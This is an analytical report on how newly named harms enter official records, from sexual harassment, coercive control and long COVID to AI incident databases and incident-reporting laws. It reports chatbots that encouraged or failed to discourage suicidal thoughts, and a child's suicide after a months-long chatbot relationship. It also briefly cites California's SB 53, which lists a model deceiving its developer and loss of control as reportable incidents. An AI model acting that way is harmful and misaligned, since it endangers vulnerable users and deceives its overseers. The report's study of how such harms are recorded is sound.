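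More than half of the women in the survey who had complained through official channels found that nothing was done. In August 1976 a second organisation, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, surveyed over 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups about sexual assault connected with work. Baker recounts that every group that replied had taken calls about it, but few had any information to offer and none had a programme to help. Some women had evidently been reporting the harm all along to organisations that had no category for it.

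### Who already had the concept

Women also went to court before the Cornell group had chosen its phrase. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts issued opinions on whether an employer who tolerated sexual coercion had broken the law against sex discrimination. Five said no, and judges described the problem as personal and isolated. The earliest opinion, *Barnes v. Train*, came in August 1974, eight months before the press release. Only Diane Williams won, in April 1976. Appeal courts began to side with the women in 1977, and the Supreme Court did so in 1986. Wood, whose claim had prompted the group to name the problem, still lost her own appeal.

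Three of the six plaintiffs, Williams, Paulette Barnes and Margaret Miller, were Black. Barnes and Williams worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller first filed complaints of race discrimination alongside sex discrimination. The three women extended a concept that the courts already recognised, and Baker argues that knowing race discrimination law helped them see that their bosses' propositions were discriminatory.

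Berenstain, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, uses this history to make a strong objection to Fricker. Fricker presents Wood as unable to make adequate sense of her experience even to herself. Berenstain replies that Fricker took this from a memoir by the activist Susan Brownmiller, not from anything Wood had said. Before she left, Wood complained about the professor to his superior, without result. At her hearing she called him a "dirty old man" who treated women as inferior beings. Her new allies at Cornell may have influenced what she said at the hearing, but she had complained to the superior before she met them.

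Berenstain also objects that Fricker's telling leaves out Black feminists and working-class women of colour, who had understood and resisted this treatment long before 1975. She quotes two women from oral histories by the anthropologist John Gwaltney. Mabel Lincoln, who had worked as a domestic servant in white homes, said that a working woman would be "called out of your name and asked out of your clothes". Nancy White said that a white man harassed Black women because nobody could stop him, and that white women saw it but knew better than to object. Both women explain the behaviour as an exercise of power, as the Cornell activists came to do.

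Berenstain also accuses Fricker of wilful ignorance, since Brownmiller discusses the Black plaintiffs in the very chapter that Fricker used, but the historical point does not depend on that accusation. On Fricker's account, women lacked a concept and needed to talk to one another, whereas on Berenstain's, many already had good descriptions and needed someone in authority to accept them. The evidence supports each account for different women. Farley's students had apparently told no one, while White and Lincoln could explain exactly what was going on. An investigator who looked only for people struggling to find words would have missed White and Lincoln.

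Even after a name for a harm has entered the law, some people may not learn it. Berenstain cites a 2010 study in which 80% of women farmworkers in California's Central Valley had experienced sexual harassment at work. California required employers to give workers' rights training in English and Spanish, but many Indigenous farmworkers speak only languages such as Zapotec, Mixtec or Triqui.

### Complaints since 1991

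The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) receives complaints of job discrimination, which it calls charges. EEOC's *Enforcement Statistics to be Posted on Web Site* (1998) lists 6,883 charges of sexual harassment in the 1991 financial year and 15,889 in 1997. The series starts 16 years after the Cornell group coined the term, too late to show how the term itself affected reporting, but it covers a period when publicity and the law both changed.

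In October 1991 Anita Hill told a televised Senate hearing that Clarence Thomas, a Supreme Court nominee and her former boss, had sexually harassed her. In November the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allowed victims of intentional sex discrimination to seek compensatory and punitive damages. Both events fell in the first two months of the EEOC's 1992 fiscal year, so annual figures can't separate their effects. The older series, in a copy held by Radford University, shows 10,532 sexual harassment charges in 1992, 53% more than in 1991. In a budget request from about this time, an EEOC official claimed that the "intense spotlight" on harassment had doubled the charges, and expected new laws to add more. The official may have been counting a different period or a narrower set of charges, but also had a reason to stress the growth.

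Race discrimination charges rose by only 4% between 1991 and 1997, so a general increase in willingness to complain is unlikely to explain the change. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the 1991 Act, which may have changed more for victims of sex discrimination because some victims of race discrimination could already claim damages under an older statute.

A change in counting rules can look like a change in behaviour. For 2010, the older series has 11,717 sexual harassment charges, while the newer one, in an archived EEOC table, has 7,944 because it leaves out charges filed with state and local agencies. Anyone who joined the two series without noticing this would see a false drop of about a third in complaints.

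The newer series covers #MeToo, the movement that spread in October 2017 after accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, when people began posting their own experiences on social media. EEOC's *Sexual Harassment in Our Nation's Workplaces* gives these figures:

| Financial year | Sexual harassment charges |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 6,862 |
| 2015 | 6,822 |
| 2016 | 6,758 |
| 2017 | 6,696 |
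| 2018 | 7,609 |
| 2019 | 7,514 |
| 2020 | 6,587 |
| 2021 | 5,581 |

Sexual harassment charges rose by 13.6% in 2018, but by 2021 they were well below their level before #MeToo. There were 27,291 from 2018 to 2021, only 153 more than from 2014 to 2017. The pandemic probably explains some of the later fall, since it kept many people out of their workplaces. Charges of all kinds were also falling, and the share that alleged sexual harassment rose from 7.7% in the first four years to 9.8% in the last four. Whether #MeToo had a lasting effect on these complaints therefore depends on whether it is measured by their number or by their share of all charges.

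Either way, most people who experience harassment still don't report it officially. According to a 2008 research review cited on the same EEOC page, 90% of those who said they had experienced it never took formal action. By then the term had existed for 33 years and had come before the Supreme Court.

### What #MeToo did to police reports

*The Effects of Social Movements* (Levy and Mattsson, 2024) provides better evidence on publicity, using data on sex crimes reported to the police in 31 OECD countries. Levy and Mattsson compared sex crimes with other crimes, and countries where the MeToo movement was strong with countries where it was weak, because simply comparing reports from before and after October 2017 would also pick up changes in policing or in crime generally.

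To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that in countries where the movement was strong, reports of sex crimes rose by 14% and reports of other crimes by 2%, a gap of 12 points. Where it was weak, they rose by 5% and 3%, a gap of 2 points. Whatever produced the 2-point gap presumably affected the strong-movement countries too, so the movement's estimated effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 points. The real estimate was also about 10%, over the first six months. In Levy and Mattsson's 2025 update of the analysis, the effect lasts until the data end, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

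To check whether the rise in reports reflected more crime, researchers looked at offences committed in eight US cities before #MeToo that victims could still report afterwards. #MeToo can't have caused those offences, yet reports of them rose even more strongly. A survey of American university students also found a higher reporting rate but fewer assaults.

The result matters here because several of the usual explanations don't apply. The crimes already had familiar names, and the movement brought no major immediate changes in the law. A change in one country's recording rules would produce the pattern only if it affected sex crimes in particular and coincided with a strong movement. The remaining explanation is publicity in a broad sense, including accusations against famous men, press coverage and personal stories, whose effects Levy and Mattsson can't separate. In the surveys they examined,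 people came to see sexual misconduct as more widespread and more serious. Levy and Mattsson found no evidence that stigma had fallen or that victims expected better treatment from the authorities.

Gauthier cautions that simpler comparisons can overstate the effect of #MeToo, because reporting of sex crimes had already been increasing for years before October 2017. He still finds a lasting effect, as Levy and Mattsson do. Their result is almost the same whether or not they adjust for earlier trends.

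An effect of 10% is modest relative to the amount that goes unreported. In eight countries with data for 2010 to 2017, victims reported 15% of sexual assaults to the police, compared with 35% of other assaults. If the 15% rose by a tenth, it would reach roughly 16.5%, although this calculation mixes data from different countries.

### Coercive control

In coercive control, one person dominates a partner or relative through a continuing pattern of acts such as isolating them, monitoring them, taking their money and threatening them. The American sociologist Evan Stark, whose book *Coercive Control* (2007) made the term widely known, reported that abused women often told him the violence wasn't the worst part. They had trouble explaining the rest to the police, who responded to separate incidents. An officer might log a smashed phone in March, a shouting match in May and a missing bank card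 in June as three minor matters, or as no crime at all.

Others had used the phrase before Stark, and the idea owes much to groups of abused women. In the early 1980s, a domestic abuse project in Duluth, Minnesota, asked such groups what their partners did to them. The staff turned the answers into the "power and control wheel", a diagram that arranges intimidation, isolation, economic abuse and other tactics around a centre labelled "power and control". The groups worked much as Farley's class had, but they produced a description of how separate acts fit together.

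The British government added coercive control to its official definition of domestic violence in 2013. This gave agencies in England and Wales a common description, but police still had no matching offence to record. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 created one, effective that December. The offence requires repeated or continuous behaviour that makes the victim either fear violence on at least two occasions or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life.

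These are the numbers of police-recorded offences as the Office for National Statistics first published them. The figures for some years leave out a police force that could not supply data.

| Year ending March | Recorded offences of coercive control |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,246 |
| 2018 | 9,053 |
| 2019 | 17,616 |
| 2020 | 24,856 |
| 2021 | 33,954 |
| 2022 | 41,626 |
| 2023 | 43,774 |
| 2024 | 45,310 |

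Recorded coercive control offences grew more than tenfold in seven years, but this is poor evidence that the behaviour became more common, or even that more victims came forward, because the count for any new offence starts at zero. The statisticians suggested that police were getting better at recognising the behaviour and using the new law, and the count's steep rise and later flattening fit that explanation. From 2018 the Home Office also required police to record a pattern offence such as this one in addition to the most serious other crime against the same victim, a requirement it dropped in 2023.

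Police records of all crimes related to domestic abuse rose from about 600,000 in the year ending March 2018 to about 850,000 in the year ending March 2024. The national crime survey, which people answer directly, showed no matching rise in abuse, so police were evidently recording more of what happened. Coercive control still made up only about one in twenty of the domestic abuse crimes they recorded in the later year.

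Police training and habit limited the effect of the new offence. Barlow, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Putting Coercive Control into Practice*, examined the files of one English police force and found that officers had missed signs of coercive control in cases they recorded as other offences, such as assault. The officers had a name for the harm, a law against it and a code for recording it, but they still worked from one incident at a time, and an assault is easier to see in a single visit than a pattern of behaviour.

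### Long COVID

Early in the pandemic, health authorities said people with mild COVID-19 usually recovered in about two weeks. In spring 2020, people who had been ill for much longer began to share their experiences online. They described exhaustion, breathlessness and symptoms that faded and came back. Many had no positive test to show a doctor, because some countries, including Britain, at first tested mainly hospital patients. A doctor could easily put the symptoms down to anxiety.

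Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid on Twitter in May 2020. In *How and why patients made Long Covid* (2021), Callard and Perego trace how other patients adopted the term, followed by journalists, doctors and the World Health Organization. They argue that Long Covid may be the first illness that patients created by finding one another on Twitter. Patients could use the name before anyone knew the cause because it described the illness only as long and connected to COVID.

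British medical bodies published a guideline in December 2020 that defined "post-COVID-19 syndrome" as symptoms lasting more than 12 weeks with no other explanation. At about the same time, family doctors in England got codes for recording it. The codes came roughly seven months after the hashtag, whereas coercive control took decades to become an offence.

Doctors then used the codes unevenly. *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* (Walker and colleagues, 2021) found long COVID codes in the records of 23,273 people out of 58 million up to April 2021. More than a quarter of general practices had never used one. The rate was 55.6 per 100,000 people in London and 20.3 in the East of England. It was 53.7 in practices that used one brand of records software and 20.9 in practices that used another. These gaps overlap, because London practices mostly used the first brand and those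 in the East of England mostly used the second.

The brand of software is unlikely to affect whether patients become ill, so much of the variation must have come from differences in recording. The total was probably also far too low. In a March 2021 survey by the Office for National Statistics, an estimated 1.1 million people in the UK, about 1.7% of the population, said they had long COVID. In the English study, only about 0.04% of patients had one of the codes in their records. The survey relied on people's own judgment and counted symptoms that had lasted as little as four weeks. These differences explain part of the fortyfold gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

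Recording remained uneven after the first months. *Clinical coding of long COVID in primary care 2020–2023* (Henderson et al., 2024) followed 19 million adults in England and found 55,465 with a long COVID code. Only about 20,000 of these codes were diagnoses, and the rest concerned referrals or assessments. New codes increased during 2021 and declined during 2022. The records alone don't show whether they declined because fewer people were developing the illness, perhaps thanks to vaccination, or because patients had stopped going to the doctor about it.

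In October 2021, American doctors got a diagnosis code for long COVID, a term that patients had invented. *Coding long COVID* (Pfaff et al., 2023) found that patients who received the diagnosis were disproportionately white, female and from areas with little poverty. Poorer communities did not have less COVID, so unequal access to a doctor who would make the diagnosis is a more likely explanation for the difference in wealth than lower infection rates.

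### Separating the word from the rest

These counts cannot isolate the effect of naming a harm because of the gaps between its naming, its official recognition and the first figures.

| Harm | Term | Official recognition | Start of the figures above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 1975 | First court victory in 1976 | 1991 |
| Coercive control | In wide use from 2007 | Government definition in 2013, offence in 2015 | Year ending March 2017 |
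| Long COVID | May 2020 | Guideline and codes in late 2020 | Codes up to April 2021 |

People can complain about a harm before it has a name, as Barnes and the callers to the crisis centres did, and they can lose even when they have the name, as Wood did on appeal. But an institution can't count such complaints together without some agreed label. Coercive control had a well-known name for eight years before police could record it as an offence, and even an official definition did not produce a count. So a name seems close to necessary for a harm to appear in the statistics, but it is clearly not sufficient.

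The best evidence is for publicity, after which police reports of crimes that already had names rose by about 10%. Publicity might increase reports more when people have never heard of the harm. The Alliance Against Sexual Coercion received a flood of calls after press coverage in 1977, but there was no comparison group. The effect of law is harder to estimate. In England and Wales, the 2015 Act created the category that the figures count, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. In the United States, the 1991 Act coincided with the Hill hearing, so their effects are hard to separate.

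How cases were recorded made some of the largest differences to the counts. Leaving out state and local agencies cut the EEOC's figure for 2010 by about a third. English medical practices using one brand of software recorded long COVID at more than two and a half times the rate of practices using the other, although regional differences may account for part of that. These figures come from different settings and don't measure quite the same thing as the #MeToo estimate. But they are large enough that changes in recording should be among the first things to check when reports of a newly named AI harm rise or fall.

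### Six criteria for a reporting system

The three histories suggest the following tests for any system meant to detect unnamed harms, including one for AI. An outsider could check whether a system passes each test.

1. The system accepts an account that fits no category and keeps the person's own words. New York's unemployment service reduced Wood's account to "personal" reasons. An outsider can check by submitting a report that matches nothing on the list and seeing what remains of it in the file.

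2. People with similar experiences can compare them, or someone compares the accounts for them. Farley's students discovered a pattern that none of them had mentioned to anyone before. Where reports are private, the operator needs staff who regularly read across them and can contact the people who wrote them.

3. Staff can connect reports about the same person or product over time. Police who logged incidents singly could not see coercive control. A system fails this test if it treats a user's fifth complaint as though it were the first.

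4. The people affected can propose a category, and the operator publishes what it decided and when. Patients named long COVID, and doctors had codes for it within the year. The dates would also let outsiders measure the detection lag, the time between the first traces of a harm and its recognition as a category.

5. The operator checks who uses a category and who doesn't, and compares the result with evidence from outside the system. More than a quarter of English practices had never used a long COVID code, and only comparisons between practices and with a survey revealed how much was missing. The check should cover language too, because some farmworkers in California could not understand the training that was meant to tell them their rights.

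6. When counting rules change, the operator says so and publishes figures on both the old and the new basis for at least one year. The two EEOC totals for 2010 show how large an apparent fall a change of rules can produce.

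## How well AI incident databases record unnamed harms

Researchers and policymakers can look up harms from AI systems in four public collections. The AI Incident Database, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository gather cases, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's cases. Nobody designed these collections to detect harms that lack a name, but it is worth testing whether they do, because readers could easily mistake a harm missing from all four for one that doesn't happen.

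### How a case gets in

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case, but the non-profit asks for the web address of a source on the submission form. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal link, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

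The bereaved parent's letter to the FTC describes one conversation with a named chatbot, and without the chatbot there would have been no joke. An offensive answer alone isn't enough, but the editors accept psychological injury, so they might admit the case if they thought the parent's distress was serious. The evidence is thin, but the database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true. However, a submission needs a web address, and the letter had none until FedScoop obtained and published it. The parent could have posted the story on social media, but editors prefer not to rely on such posts unless they are the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate them.

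After adding a case, the editor attaches the full text of the source and writes a neutral description of about 500 characters. The attached text would include the parent's own words, even if the description used different terms for the event. If a source raises a concern but identifies no qualifying event, editors file it as an "issue" instead of an incident.

People play a smaller part in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that begins with Event Registry, a service that groups news articles about the same event. For each group that involves AI, language models read a summary and label the group an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the group gets the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles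 to write a title and summary and to fill in the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. About 1,000 groups a day yield roughly 10 incidents and hazards according to one passage, and 30 according to another.

The models initially process only an article's summary, so they could screen out a harm that appears only in the tenth paragraph of an article about a product update. As of September 2025, users couldn't submit missed cases themselves because the OECD was still developing a submission process.

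The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm. The word "sudden" fits poorly with harms that build up over months. The repository's harm taxonomy, presented in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), is more promising. The paper argues that existing taxonomies typically serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public, and it offers one that others can extend.

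The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of risk, and scores their severity for 10 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and harm to human rights. The tracker also lacks any incidents that the database's editors reject.

| Collection | Where cases come from | Who can submit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
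| AI Incident Database | News, official documents and other published sources | Anyone with a source to link to | Alleged harm or near harm |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Nobody, as of September 2025 | Actual harm, with hazards labelled separately |
| AIAAIC Repository | Mostly news, legal and regulatory reports | Anyone | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Only through the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database |

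In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them, according to MIT tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). It had held just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the three collections in September 2026 and merged the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two-thirds of these (6,129) were only in the OECD monitor, which depends entirely on news coverage.

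### Tangible and intangible harm

The AI Incident Database hosts three taxonomies that outside groups contributed for labelling the cases it accepts. One covers the technical causes of failures, another is the MIT scheme, and the third comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

CSET's scheme first divides harm into tangible and intangible. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines tangible harm as material harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, that an outsider can observe and verify with certainty. People generally can't directly observe intangible harm, such as psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation or loss of trust, even when they can see its cause and effects. For example, if a child sees a violent video on YouTube and cries, a bystander could see the video and the tears but not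 the harm itself, which might occur even if the child didn't cry.

CSET separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree much more about tangible harm. Its annotators disagreed more often over whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case they reviewed, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so it failed to broadcast the action. Some people consider this an inconvenience, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

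The general framework lets users add categories and includes an "Other" category for new types of harm. But the version that CSET built for the AI Incident Database records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, different treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these three because they were relatively easy to assess, interested the policy community and occurred fairly often in the database. They acknowledge that psychological harm is relevant and say that later editions may record it.

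Leaving out a category because the harm seems rare is circular. The database draws largely on news, so a harm that journalists seldom cover will seldom appear in it, and will then seem too rare to deserve a category. Without a category, the harm is harder to count and so harder to bring to journalists' attention.

Psychological harm can still enter the CSET data through its consequences. Hoffmann and Frase note that it may lead to medical treatment and therefore to financial loss, which is tangible. The data would then reflect access to treatment as well as harm, because a user who paid for six months of therapy after an exchange with a chatbot would have a recordable harm, while one who couldn't afford therapy might have none.

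CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so later editions now look unlikely. Those incidents make up at most 22% of the incidents in the database as of March 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports have only basic details, such as a date, a description and the parties involved, because the taxonomy fields are optional.

Automatic labelling solves the coverage problem and can be very consistent. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models sort incidents into the 24 risk types of the MIT scheme, and the models agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. But agreement between models, like agreement between human raters, doesn't prove that the categories fit the incidents.

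### Two cases tested on paper

Suppose a company withdraws an AI companion and a user grieves for it, or a chatbot gives worse answers to users who mention a disability. Applying the published rules to these two cases shows how editors or models would probably treat them, but only a search of the live records would show what the databases contain.

**Grief for a withdrawn companion.** The withdrawal has a date, so it counts as a specific event for the AI Incident Database, and the system is easy to identify. Harm is harder to prove. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude "ordinary friction", and they warn that thousands of complaints about an outage don't make it an incident. Their warning concerns temporary outages, not permanent withdrawals, but an editor might well apply the same rule to a thousand posts from people who miss their companions. A report of one person whom a doctor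 had treated for grief would have a better chance of being included.

If the case were accepted, it would have no obvious place in CSET's categories, which leave out psychological harm. The MIT scheme has a heading for problems in human-computer interaction, which fits but doesn't mention loss. The OECD's definition covers harm to a person's health, so a model might accept a news story that described the grief as a mental health problem and reject one that treated the withdrawal as business news. Of the four, the AIAAIC Repository has the written definition that fits the case best, because it mentions sudden losses.

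**Worse answers after a user discloses a disability.** CSET records different treatment based on a protected characteristic and the MIT scheme covers discrimination, so the right label exists, but it would be hard to get this harm recorded as an incident. As with the skewed job adverts, the first evidence would probably come from an audit, in this case one that sent the same questions with and without the disclosure. Atherton and McGregor exclude degraded performance that has no meaningful consequences, and they treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. The audit's finding would therefore be recorded as an issue, and no incident would be counted until somebody could show that a particular person had acted on a worse answer and been harmed as a result.

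The OECD's models might classify a news story about the audit as a hazard, or as an incident if the article described a violation of rights. The AIAAIC definition includes potential harm but requires a sudden event, and a gradual difference in quality hardly qualifies as one.

A database may record the grieving user's harm but have no suitable category for it. Adding categories would help with that, but not with the disabled user's harm, which already fits a category but may never be recorded. To record it, the databases would have to accept patterns as well as events.

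Anyone who runs the live search should try many different words. An editor who had never heard of grief for a chatbot might have written "distress", "service change" or "user backlash", and a search for "grief" would miss the entry. Searching the full text of the attached reports could also help, because the original wording is more likely to survive there.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children left out

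*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when researchers try to label cases from these sources. The researchers collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

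After a pilot, two researchers separately gave each incident one code for harm to an individual child or small group, one for harm to society, and one for the main way in which the system or the people running it had failed. They settled disagreements by discussion. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for types of failure. Both figures are below the 0.80 conventionally required for firm conclusions. For judgments about whether a case carried a plausible worst-case risk, kappa, a related measure, was 0.58. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional.

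The two largest categories of individual harm were harm to representation, dignity and social identity, with 475 incidents, and psychological harm, with 409. Sexualisation alone accounted for 316. Public sources evidently do report psychological harm, so CSET's decision to leave it out hid harm that other researchers could find and code.

In 112 incidents, or 8.4%, the available reports didn't support any category of individual harm. These incidents may include unnamed harms, but some of the reports may have been too short, and others may have described a danger to the public without saying what happened to a particular child. Someone would have to reread the reports on all 112 to find out. They would be a good place to start looking for unnamed harms, because researchers rarely publish how many cases fit none of their categories.

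Some categories in the codebook had no cases, including "anxiety / distress", "desensitization" and "stigmatization". The zero for "anxiety / distress" is misleading because the study also counted 36 cases of "emotional distress", and the coders probably used only one of the two overlapping labels. Readers can't tell from an empty category whether the harm is rare, unreported or recorded under another heading.

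The rule of one code per incident also hides how some harms develop. A fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot on Character.AI. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, under physical harm. The effect of the relationship on him before his death appears only in the code for failure, as overreliance or misleading humanlike design. If he had survived, the news might not have covered the case, and it would then not have been recorded.

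Jiao and colleagues warn that public sources probably undercount harms such as dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting trouble with regulating emotions, because these build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone can report. They did find 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, which also develops slowly. This suggests that a familiar name helps, since people have long had the concept of addiction and can apply it to a new product.

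None of the 1,331 incidents included a child's own account; all were reported by third parties such as journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms. Second-hand reports can reveal harms that the victim doesn't recognise, but an adult who reports on a child will probably use an adult's concept to describe what went wrong. Without first-hand accounts for comparison, nobody can tell how well that concept fits.

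### The six criteria applied

Published rules and methods give enough information to judge the databases on most of the criteria from the earlier histories, but they don't show how well staff follow them.

The first criterion was that a system should accept an account that fits no category and keep the person's own words. The AI Incident Database does this for accounts with a source to link to. Its taxonomies are optional, and editors must preserve the source's wording. The OECD monitor replaces journalists' wording with a model's summary. AIAAIC accepts submissions from the public, but only about events that are already public.

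All four databases partly meet the second criterion, which is that accounts can be compared. Editors of the AI Incident Database link related incidents, and the OECD's software looks for the 10 most similar existing summaries whenever it adds an event. But that software is designed to detect whether two stories concern the same event, not whether two strangers have suffered the same unfamiliar harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* goes further by sorting the monitor's reports into 14 themes. All of these methods work from published stories, not from private experiences like those Farley's students compared.

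The AI Incident Database does best on the third criterion, connecting reports over time. Editors attach later reports to the original incident, and anyone can look up every incident involving a given product. Users can't easily find every incident involving the same person, though, because editors prefer to leave harmed people anonymous. The OECD monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A harm that surfaced in March, June and September would look like three unrelated events, much as police once saw coercive control as a series of unrelated incidents.

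On the fourth criterion, the AI Incident Database accepts whole taxonomies from outside people and organisations if the quality is good enough. This helps researchers more than a user with a new word for a harm. The editors also revise their vocabulary. The October 2026 version of the guide added "epistemic integrity", people's ability to know and check things, as an interest that AI can harm. The OECD's categories come from an expert group.

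The fifth criterion requires an operator to check who is missing from its records. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge likely gaps, including harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration. The OECD also says its recorded incidents are probably only a subset of the total. Neither source describes a routine comparison with outside evidence.

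Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, treat database counts as a minimum and look for other evidence of the total. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Three of the 12 were composite records, including one about an OpenAI statement that gave a figure for the number of users. One record can evidently cover one person or many, so the incident count is a poor measure of how many people a harm affects.

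The sixth criterion concerns changes in counting rules. The AI Incident Database publishes a dated version history and warns researchers that merging two entries can change the totals. The OECD switched to labelling cases with language models in November 2024, announced the change and began relabelling older cases the same way. That should make the series consistent, but it doesn't replace publishing a year of figures under both the old and new methods.

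| Criterion | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepts uncategorised accounts in the person's words | Partly, if there is a source to link to | No | Partly, if the event is public | No |
| 2. Compares similar experiences | Partly, through links and search | Partly, through software and themes | Partly, through a public repository | Partly, through filters |
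| 3. Connects reports over time | Yes for products, not for people | No | Not assessed | Same as AI Incident Database |
| 4. Lets those affected propose categories | Partly, by contributing a taxonomy | No | Partly, since others can extend its taxonomy | No |
| 5. Checks who is missing | Partly, by listing likely gaps | Partly, by admitting incompleteness | Not assessed | No |
| 6. Explains changes in counting | Partly, without parallel figures | Partly, without parallel figures | Not assessed | Not assessed |

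A "no" means the published methods provide no way to meet the criterion. The AIAAIC Repository has the most gaps in the table, and filling them would require a closer look at how its editors work.

### What the law requires companies to report

If the law required companies to report the harms they already know about, the databases could include harms that no journalist has covered. Companies currently volunteer very little. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and found that the companies providing or deploying the AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of them.

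The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest reporting duty. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for the rest. The reports go to national authorities, and the public does not see them.

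Both test cases could in principle meet this definition, because grief could count as serious harm to health and worse answers as a breach of anti-discrimination law. But Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an ordinary companion app or chatbot may not be one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) also reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before those dates. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

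California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
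- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopted California's definition. Neither test case would come close to meeting that definition. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

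American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, so their filings are another place to look for records of AI harms. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents, either before it happened or in their next filing. For half of the incidents, the company did neither. Filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies apparently disclose the harms that might cost them money. Unnamed harms are unlikely to cost them money, since few people will sue over something they can't describe.

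### The case for strict entry rules

The people who run these databases could fairly object that meeting the six criteria would require a different kind of institution. The AI Incident Database publishes allegations about named companies and sometimes named people. If editors accepted accounts that nobody could trace to an event, a competitor or a prankster could fill it with false reports, and companies would have an excuse to dismiss the rest. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to set the threshold so high that only severe injuries qualify, and they count an unjustified account suspension as a possible incident.

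The editors don't claim that their records are complete. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has no incidents. Much of the damage comes from people who ignore that warning and treat a count of zero as a sign that nothing went wrong.

Sidhu and colleagues defend the use of multiple taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine who has to report, but different taxonomies can answer different questions about the same incident, such as why a system failed or what harm it did. Reasonable people can also disagree about how to classify an incident, and a single official scheme would hide that disagreement. This is a good argument against forcing everyone to use CSET's categories, and it leaves room for a taxonomy of psychological harms. But Sidhu and colleagues also report that nobody has applied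 any of the taxonomies to the whole database. Adding a taxonomy also wouldn't capture incidents that the editors have rejected.

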